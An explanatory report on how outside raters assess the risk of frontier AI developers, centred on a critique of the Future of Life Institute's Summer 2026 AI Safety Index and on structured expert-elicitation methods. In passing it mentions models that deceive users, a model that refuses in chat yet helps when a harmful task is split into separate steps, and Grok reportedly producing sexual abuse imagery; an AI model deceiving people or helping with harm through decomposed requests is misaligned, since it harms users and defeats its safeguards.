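# Expert judgement and quantitative indicators in rating the risks of frontier AI developers

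## What is being rated when an AI developer is called risky?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the group changes as companies catch up or fall behind. Customers, investors, insurers and legislators want to know how dangerous these companies' work is, but few can inspect it themselves. Several outside organisations therefore publish ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), first published in November 2024, a panel of experts gives each company letter grades.

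Some ratings of AI developers rest on expert judgement. Specialists read the evidence and choose a grade, a rank or a concern level, which is a category such as low, moderate or high for how worried they are. Other ratings rest on quantitative indicators, which are numbers produced by a stated rule for counting or measuring, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the number of safety practices that a company has published. Raters mean different things by "risky", so the ratings do not all measure the same thing.

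### Capability, propensity, safeguards and residual risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that standards bodies use the word "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer with secure revenue and a dangerous product would look safe under ISO 31000 and risky under Guide 51. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the safety meaning, as does most of the debate about frontier developers.

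Harm of that kind depends on several things that ratings often run together:

- **Capability** is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. An example is whether it can find an unknown security flaw in a widely used program.
- **Propensity** is how the model tends to behave with the capabilities it has, for instance how often it deceives its users. "Alignment", in the vocabulary of Bengio and colleagues, is a propensity to act in line with human intentions.
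- **Safeguards and governance** belong to the company. They include filters on what goes into and comes out of a model, limits on who may use it, protection against theft, and rules about who can stop a release.
- **Residual risk** is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

Only residual risk answers the question of how likely a company is to cause serious harm. The other three help to determine it, and a company can do badly on one of them and still pose less risk than a rival. Take an example with invented figures. In one year 1,000 people try to get help with an attack from Company A's model, and another 1,000 try the same with Company B's. A has weak safeguards, and half the attempts get through. B is much better run and lets through one in fifty. But A's model is far less capable: its help raises the chance that an attack succeeds by one in a million, while B's raises it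 by one in ten thousand. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then:

- Company A: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.0005
- Company B: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.002

B's safeguards are 25 times tighter than A's, yet B poses four times the risk. If A's model then catches up with B's while A's safeguards stay the same, A's figure rises to 0.05, which is 25 times B's. A rating of safeguards alone would put the companies in the wrong order in the first year and the right order in the second. It would also give early warning of the change, which is a good reason to rate safeguards even where they do not determine the present level of risk.

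The sum also depends on a baseline. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If the attackers could get the same help from a model anyone can download, A's figure should be smaller still.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar logic to the models that developers use in-house. In its scheme, harm requires means, motive and opportunity together. Loose access controls provide the opportunity, but the means are missing if the model lacks dangerous skills.

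Published ratings seldom try to measure residual risk itself. The Future of Life Institute describes its 37 indicators as indicators of "responsible conduct". Its July 2026 grades, including a C+ for Anthropic and an F for Mistral, show whose conduct the panel thought more responsible, but not whose models are more likely to contribute to a disaster. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it, so such a score can mix propensity with safeguards.

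### Why a company is not its best-known model

A company runs many models at once, including older and newer versions, variants for particular customers, and research models that no outsider has seen. An assessor who judges one of them correctly can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating a part as enough to judge the whole.

Internal use is the clearest example of what a test of a developer's public model does not cover. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues, who collect these cases, add that internal models often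 have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code. Staff may also use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters, and some models may never be released to the public.

Security is also a property of the company. A developer can protect its public service well, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its stored model weights exposed. The weights are the learned numbers that define a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run the stolen model without the company's filters, and the public service's refusal rate is then a poor measure of the danger. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

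The opposite error is also possible, because a model with a worrying tendency to deceive may do little harm behind strong controls. A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help carry it out when other software has it work through a long series of separate steps.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should take the company as the main unit and look at its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They concede that this is hard. Most outside evaluators have the same access as an ordinary user, and most assessments concentrate on models. An outside rating of a company is therefore often a rating of its public models and documents. That may be enough for a firm choosing a model for its customer-service desk, but a legislator worried about theft or sabotage needs more.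 Turning model scores into a company score also requires judgement. The rater may use the score of the flagship model, the score of the worst model or an average weighted by use, and the ranking of companies can change with that choice.

### What grades and numbers allow one to say

Ratings use different types of scale, and the type determines which statements about the ratings make sense. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed the usual division into four types in 1946.

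A nominal scale sorts things into categories without ranking them, such as the country in which a developer has its headquarters. It shows only whether two things are in the same category. An ordinal scale ranks the categories, so one can be called worse than another, but the distances between them have no fixed size. Letter grades and concern levels are ordinal, so the step from low to moderate concern may differ in size from the step from moderate to high. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Only a ratio scale, which has a true zero, can support a claim that one thing is twice as much or twice as bad as another.

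Raters often write ordinal categories as numbers, which can suggest information that the categories don't contain. The Future of Life Institute uses the American college convention, in which a B counts as 3.0 and a D as 1.0, so a B appears to be worth three times as much as a D. If one point were added to every grade, a B would be 4.0 and a D 2.0, and the ratio would fall to two even though no company had changed.

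A number can also be on a ratio scale for one purpose but not for another. A model that complies with 20 out of 100 harmful requests fails twice as often as one that complies with 10, but it is not necessarily twice as dangerous, since the ten additional failures may be trivial. Similarly, a company that has published ten safety practices is not necessarily twice as safe as a competitor that has published five. A claim of "twice the risk" requires an estimate of risk itself, such as the probability of a specified harm within a specified period.

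### Validity, reliability and comparability

Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what it claims to measure. A refusal test can be a valid measure of refusals but a poor measure of a company's risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on benchmarks (standardised tests) do not by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

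Reliability is the degree to which a rating comes out the same when someone repeats it. For expert judgement, the most important form is inter-rater reliability, which means that different assessors give the same evidence the same rating. Tests can also be unreliable. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest mean safety scores, but no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons. Each model had gone through only ten evaluations. A larger set may well confirm real differences, as the paper predicts, but ten evaluations per model are too few to show them, and much of the order in a ranking based on them could be due to chance. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a model misbehave, can also change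 with the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack.

A rating can be reliable without being valid. For example, any two people who count the pages of a company's safety framework (its published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks) will get the same number, but page count is almost useless as a measure of safety.

Ratings can be compared across companies, over time and between raters. Comparing companies requires the same standard and similar evidence for each. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts public evidence on ten models onto one scale for seven indicators, but warns that this does not make the underlying tests equivalent; 13 of its 70 basic values are estimates. Comparing ratings over time requires the standard to stay the same. If a panel expects more of companies in 2026 than it did in 2024, a company that has changed nothing will get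 a lower grade. The AI systems being assessed also change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about one can become misleading within days or weeks. Raters differ in how harshly they grade. A harsh rater who grades every company lowers all the grades without changing the companies' order, but one who grades only some of them can change it.

### The main kinds of assessment

Each family includes more and less structured methods. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades companies one by one, and its final scores are averages of the experts' separate grades. These averages are not a consensus, which requires experts to see each other's judgements and move towards agreement. The Delphi method aims for consensus by having experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds and letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial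 Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI rather than companies.

To produce indicators, analysts can apply a rubric (a list of criteria with scoring rules and often weights) to what companies have published, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does. Testers can instead measure the models themselves, and some composite indicators combine test results with information about what companies disclose.

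| Kind of assessment | Evidence | Who or what scores it | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Public documents, test results, company survey | Experts, each with their own weights | Letter grades and their average | Future of Life Institute |
| Structured elicitation | Experts' knowledge and the group's earlier answers | Experts, in several rounds | Ratings of probability, severity and concern | Noetel |
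| Rubric | Published safety frameworks | Analysts with weighted criteria | Percentages | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
| Model tests | Models' responses to test requests | The scoring rule of each test | An index of refusals and answers | Artificial Analysis |
| Mixed composite | Test results and company disclosures, with some estimates | Analysts who convert them to one scale | Indicator scores and a composite for each model | *EvalSafetyGap* |

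The families differ only in degree, because every indicator contains judgement. Someone has to decide what to count. Artificial Analysis gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones; a tester who cared only about misuse could give full marks to a model that refused everything. Someone also has to decide how much each item is worth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a weight of 40 per cent to a criterion on whether a company shows that its deployment safeguards are sufficient. One company had described a process for showing this, but only for models it was not considering for external release, and the analysts gave the company a score of 25 per cent. Another careful reader of the same passage could have defended a score of 15 or 40 per cent.

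Expert panels often use indicators too. The Future of Life Institute gives its seven experts evidence that includes benchmark results, and they decide how to weigh it. Rubric designers exercise their judgement when they choose criteria and weights. They put these in writing, so an outsider who disagrees can change a weight and recalculate the score. Outsiders cannot do this with the panel's grades because the individual grades are confidential. But a panel member can take account of a broken promise that a rubric's criteria do not cover.

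## How does an expert panel grade AI developers?

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the fourth so far, in July 2026. It grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, only a handful of which are numerical. Seven outside experts then grade the companies on that evidence.

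### Choosing companies and collecting evidence

The institute chose the companies based on the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and on whether they were still investing in new frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is new in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. Last place in the index therefore means last among nine selected companies, and many weaker or more careless developers may have no grade.

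The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies on severe risks, under criteria borrowed from the non-profit SaferAI |
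| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: research papers, company policies, interviews, news reports, and the system cards in which developers describe a new model's tests and limits. The grades do not reflect a US order later in June that suspended Anthropic's new Fable 5 model.

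The institute also sent each company a survey of 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Companies may skip questions, and the institute publishes the answers, so it learns from the survey only what a company is willing to make public.

Staff arrange all this in grading sheets, one set per domain, with a column for each company. Under tests for biological and chemical risks, for example, the column for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of evaluation, including attempts by nine biologists and two chemists to get dangerous help from the model. The column for Mistral Large 3 contains only "Not Mentioned". The capability sheets concentrate on released models because companies disclose too little about internal ones. Anthropic's column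 therefore covers Opus 4.7, even though the company had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April. Different sheets can also cover different models from the same company, as with xAI, whose capability tests concern Grok 4.1 and whose benchmark results come from Grok 4.3.

### How reviewers turn evidence into letters

Each domain has a scale that describes the grades in words. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong validity and independent review. A C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. Reviewers can add a plus or minus and explain their grades in comments.

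These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could fail or all could do well, and adding Mistral need not change any other company's grade. The standards can still become stricter, because an A requires the state of the art, which keeps advancing.

The scales also combine several qualities in one grade. In Information Sharing, a B requires clear disclosure and public support for most safety initiatives, while an F covers messaging that undermines regulation. A company that discloses a lot but lobbies hard against new laws fits part of both descriptions. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter more.

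The grades for Current Harms depend heavily on that freedom. The sheet reports four sets of safety tests. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 have the same overall score on three: 0.87 on HELM Safety, 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM, each out of 1. On the fourth, from the Center for AI Safety, Grok did better, scoring 47.1 to Gemini's 57.7 (lower is better). Yet Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F. The reviewers' comments on xAI concern the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with Grok and its use to make nude images of people, including minors. The reviewers also mention lawsuits over deaths and self-harm in connection with Google DeepMind, but evidently judged its record less severely. Meta had no results on any of the four sets of tests but received a D-, with reviewers citing its record on children's safety.

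An average of the test scores would have put xAI level with Google DeepMind or ahead of it. The panel counted harm that the tests missed, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much each incident lowered a company's grade, or whether the same incident would have lowered another company's grade as much.

Reviewers may have treated companies unequally on military use, a new indicator in this edition. The sheets describe military work, or allegations of it, for all nine companies. According to the institute, however, reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which drew criticism for "questionable military engagements". They may have considered it for the others without saying so, but readers cannot tell from the comments.

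Reviewers can also depart from the scale's wording. In Safety Frameworks, an F is for companies with no credible framework. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework, but only DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for dedicated safety teams. The distinction is sensible, but it means a D- in this domain doesn't guarantee that a company has a framework.

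### From seven reviewers to one score

Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. For each company, the institute averages the grades within each domain, then the six domain scores with equal weight. If the same reviewers grade every company in a domain, a harsh reviewer lowers every company's score in that domain. Comparisons between domains are less reliable. Existential Safety has the lowest grades in the index, and some of the gap could come from which experts graded it.

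Keeping grades confidential may make reviewers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how much they disagreed. A domain average of 2.0 (a C) could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. Readers would have good reason to trust the average more if the reviewers agreed.

The final score is an average of the reviewers' separate grades rather than a consensus, and the institute reports no round in which reviewers see or discuss one another's grades. Its summary can suggest more agreement than this process requires. The summary states that panelists judged the companies' work on existential safety "entirely inadequate", but in the detailed findings the phrase appears as one reviewer's comment on Anthropic's plan. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by NDTV, presented it as a verdict on efforts "across the board".

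### The Summer 2026 scorecard

The table gives the published scores and letter grades. As a check, the last column gives the average of each company's six domain grades, counting A as 4.0, B as 3.0 and so on, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters |
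|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
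| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the numerical domain scores, not the rounded values that the letters show. The rounding appears to go downwards. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI's 0.65 became an F although a D- starts at 0.7. If a domain score of 2.9 is shown as a B-, converting the letter back to a number gives 2.7. For all nine companies, the letters average less than the published score.

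Most of the lost information is at the bottom of the scale, where an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai on letter grades but behind it by 0.01 on the published score, a gap too small to mean anything. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by a single step of 0.3, its domain score would have risen by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. A change of that size would barely affect the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta.

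Letter grades can also be inconsistent when margins are small. The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the results text in the same document lists its score of 2.28 as a C+. The text also gives C- as the highest grade in Existential Safety, while the highest in the table is a D+. The decimal score is a better guide for close comparisons, as long as the reader doesn't rely on the second decimal place.

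### Comparing one edition with another

The Future of Life Institute has changed the index's size and make-up from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Highest overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (November) | 6 | 42 | 7 | C |
| Summer 2025 (July) | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ |
| Winter 2025 (December) | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ |
| Summer 2026 (July) | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ |

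The rise from C to C+ after the first edition is weak evidence of change in the industry, because the set of indicators also changed so much. The last two editions are more alike. The institute kept all 35 of the Winter 2025 indicators and added two, on military use and on companies' responses to major safety incidents. The panel stayed largely the same, with Robert Trager of Oxford University as its new member.

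Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept their grades. The evidence for a real change is strongest for Meta, which published a fuller safety framework in April 2026 and a detailed risk report on its new model, Muse Spark. Reviewers credited Meta with better threat modelling (a more careful account of how serious harm could come about).

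xAI's fall is harder to interpret. Reviewers criticised its weak testing and the harm involving Grok, so its conduct probably explains part of it. But both new indicators belong to Current Harms, where xAI received an F. The company also left the survey unanswered this time, after answering the one for Winter 2025. A different panel, looking at different indicators and with less information from the company, might have lowered the grade even if xAI had changed nothing.

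The grades also don't follow the trend that the institute stresses most. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to danger thresholds. Yet only one of the four companies' grades fell, while one rose and two stayed the same. An overall grade combines many changes, so better disclosure or more testing can offset a serious retreat. To separate changes in the companies from changes in the panel, the institute could ask reviewers to regrade some of the previous edition's sheets along with the new ones.

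### The institute's own position

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute that convenes the panel has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Strong views on AI risk are common among people who study it, and they do not make a grade wrong, but a panel that doubted such risks would probably have given most of these companies higher grades.

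The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its views. One indicator in Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Z.ai's chief executive signed it. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, but none of those companies' leaders did. A company that manages its risks carefully could still do badly on this indicator because it opposes such a ban.

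Whether a company answers the institute's survey is also an indicator. The five companies that answered hold the top five places, but it is unclear whether good answers raised their grades or companies with more to show were more willing to answer. The direct effect of answering is probably small. With equal weights, the survey would be one of ten indicators in one of six domains, or a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from F to A on it would add less than 0.07 to that score.

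The survey's indirect effect is probably larger. Before the panel sees whistleblowing policies, staff score them from 0 to 10, giving zero where they have no information. Google DeepMind had not published its policy but described it in the survey. It averaged 5.6, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which had both published theirs. If Google DeepMind had ignored the survey, it would have lost much of that score.

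Removing a domain from the scorecard gives a rough test of how much the institute's priorities affect the ranking. Existential Safety is the domain closest to the institute's mission, and the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. Removing it raises Anthropic's average letter grade from 2.55 to 2.80 but does not change the order of the nine companies when ranked by letter grade. Removing Information Sharing instead also leaves the order unchanged. This test cannot detect bias in the grades for the other domains.

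### Missing evidence, open models and Chinese law

Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Nor can it assess spending on the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company could prevent their theft. Safety culture is also hard to document. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F in Governance and Accountability. Some reviewers found little to evaluate for these companies, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers, which may mean that nobody suffered retaliation or that nobody dared to complain.

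The institute describes the benchmark results in Current Harms as a minimum. They leave out effects on education, the concentration of power, environmental costs and other harms that are hard to measure or attribute to one company.

Mistral objects to the framework. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can download a model, modify it and add the controls they need. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit this way of developing AI, and told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source work. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the AFP report that he was very disappointed by Mistral's last place and that the institute had reached out "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. The unanswered survey explains some of the missing evidence, but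 Tegmark's comments do not address Mistral's objection.

Part of the objection is fair. One indicator asks whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. A developer that releases its weights can hardly do well on it, since users can change the model as they like. The institute also admits that the index does not capture the concentration of power, which is the harm Mistral says openness prevents. But most of Mistral's poor result has other causes. A company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and can still report tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests arguably matter more for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Mistral also had the worst overall result on all four sets of safety tests, whereas Z.ai, which also releases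 its leading model's weights, received a C- in Current Harms.

Chinese companies are also hard to compare with American ones, because American developers often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers work under binding rules, technical standards and official drafts that signal what will soon be required. A reviewer who looked only for voluntary policies could wrongly conclude that Chinese developers were negligent. The institute therefore includes a section on Chinese regulation in its grading sheets, where it explains, for example, that Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, with fines and suspension of service among the possible penalties. In this edition the sheets also cite state laws from California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers may use all of this as context, but the institute does not tell them how much credit to give for obeying the law.

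The context helps less with risks the law doesn't cover. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, and all three Chinese companies received an F in Risk Assessment. The institute adds that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. A customer may not care whether a company adopted a safeguard by choice or because a law required it, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know how the company would behave in a country without that law.

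## How can expert judgement be collected in a structured way?

The Future of Life Institute only averages its reviewers' separate grades, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer would have changed a grade after hearing a colleague's reasons. Engineers, volcanologists and health officials also rely on experts when they lack adequate data. Researchers have developed fixed procedures, known as structured expert elicitation, for collecting such judgements. Three of the best known are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. These methods reduce particular errors but cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack.

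### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the Delphi method in 1963. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer alone, often with written reasons. The coordinator removes the names and sends everyone a summary, such as a chart of the answers with the comments beside it. The experts can then revise their answers. The coordinator repeats the process for a planned number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

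Anonymity is meant to reduce conformity and deference to status. In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and whoever speaks first can influence everyone else. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use in that field, describes the reduced influence of social pressure as a major strength. The exchange of reasons is meant to remove disagreement that comes from misunderstanding. For example, if one expert counts a company's internal models and another does not, their ratings may differ even though they agree about the facts.

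Some pressure to conform remains, because an expert with an unusual answer can see on the chart that nobody else shares it. An expert who moves towards the middle may have learned something, or may only be tired of standing out. Those who disagree most may also drop out. Closer agreement in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the group is right, unless the written reasons show what changed people's minds.

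### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The steps, as set out by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, are:

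1. **Investigate.** Each expert clarifies what the question means, looks for evidence and gives a private first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see how their estimates compare, and a facilitator helps them to question one another's evidence and settle differences over wording.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second and final estimate, again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

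The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose ambiguous wording, not to reach a consensus. Experts make their second estimates privately, which limits groupthink because nobody has to defend changing or keeping their estimate in front of the group.

The protocol's four-part question deals with two other errors, anchoring and overconfidence. Suppose experts are asked how many of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index will have a published safety framework at the end of 2027. Five had one when the index came out. The facilitator asks for the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then the best guess, and then how confident the expert is that the range contains the true number. An expert might answer 5, 8, 6 and 80 per cent. People who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so the facilitator asks for the extremes first. The confidence figures can be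 checked over several questions. If an expert gives ranges for ten similar questions and is 70 per cent confident in each, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before combining them. A simple method is to widen each range in proportion to the change in confidence level. For example, if an expert is 60 per cent sure that a value lies between 4 and 8, with a best guess of 6, the range at the 90 per cent level becomes 3 to 9. This method assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to confidence, which the expert has not stated.

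Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question when asking for the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. They also recommend holding back background material until experts have made their first estimate, since experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures.

### Cooke's classical model

Many panels give every member the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. Scientists used it throughout the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also list uses in public health and civil aviation safety. The model mainly targets overconfidence, and it prevents reputation from being used in place of accuracy. There is good reason to test experts, since Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*,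 found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate.

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' field, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. The analyst then calculates two scores.

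The calibration score, C, shows how well the true values fit the expert's stated probabilities. About 5 per cent of them should fall below the expert's lowest value, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above the highest value. With N seed questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and finds the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would exceed the result. This is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A score close to zero therefore means poor calibration.

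The information score, I, shows how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a broad background distribution. Someone who always answers "between zero and a billion" will rarely be wrong but will score almost nothing for information. For two experts, A and B, the weight of A is:

w(A) = C(A) × I(A) / [C(A) × I(A) + C(B) × I(B)]

With more experts, the denominator is the sum of every expert's product. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgement the best score on the seed questions.

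In the following example, with invented data, two experts have answered ten seed questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals, from lowest to highest | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Product | 0.544 | 0.160 |
| Weight | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Expert B is twice as informative, but four of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, when only about one should have. Suppose A's answers imply a 5 per cent chance of more than 100 serious AI incidents next year, while B's imply 25 per cent. Equal weights give 15 per cent. Performance weights give 0.77 × 5 + 0.23 × 25, or about 10 per cent. If the cut-off were above 0.10, B would get no weight and the answer would be 5 per cent.

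Experts often differ greatly in how well calibrated they are. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, one common form of performance weighting did no better than the best expert alone. The result from a panel with many famous names can therefore depend on just one or two people, which may be hard to defend when the companies they judge ask who decided.

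The method of averaging also matters, even with equal weights. An analyst can average the experts' probabilities, as in the example, or average the ends of their ranges. The second method is simpler, and an analyst might easily use it with ranges from the IDEA protocol, but it tends to give combined ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke report that its results failed a calibration test at the 5 per cent level in 18 of the 33 studies.

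### Do performance weights work on new questions?

Weights should do well on the seed questions used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. How well the weights do on other questions matters more, but researchers can rarely test this directly because they consult experts when the real answers are unavailable. They therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the others.

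The decision analyst Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time in 14 earlier studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test, eventually to 40 studies, and found that performance weights did worse on questions left out of the weighting. Eggstaff and colleagues split the questions in a great many ways, which gave them 75 million predictions. In 74 per cent of these, the performance-weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the true value than the equally weighted panel's. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions in each of the 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be 0.001.

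In that last test, a panel's overall score was its calibration multiplied by its information. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panels had only about 75 per cent of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones but about twice the information, so they scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Someone who needs a good central estimate may accept that trade-off, but a regulator who wants to know whether a disaster can be ruled out has more to lose from ranges that are too narrow, and should at least see the equally weighted result too.

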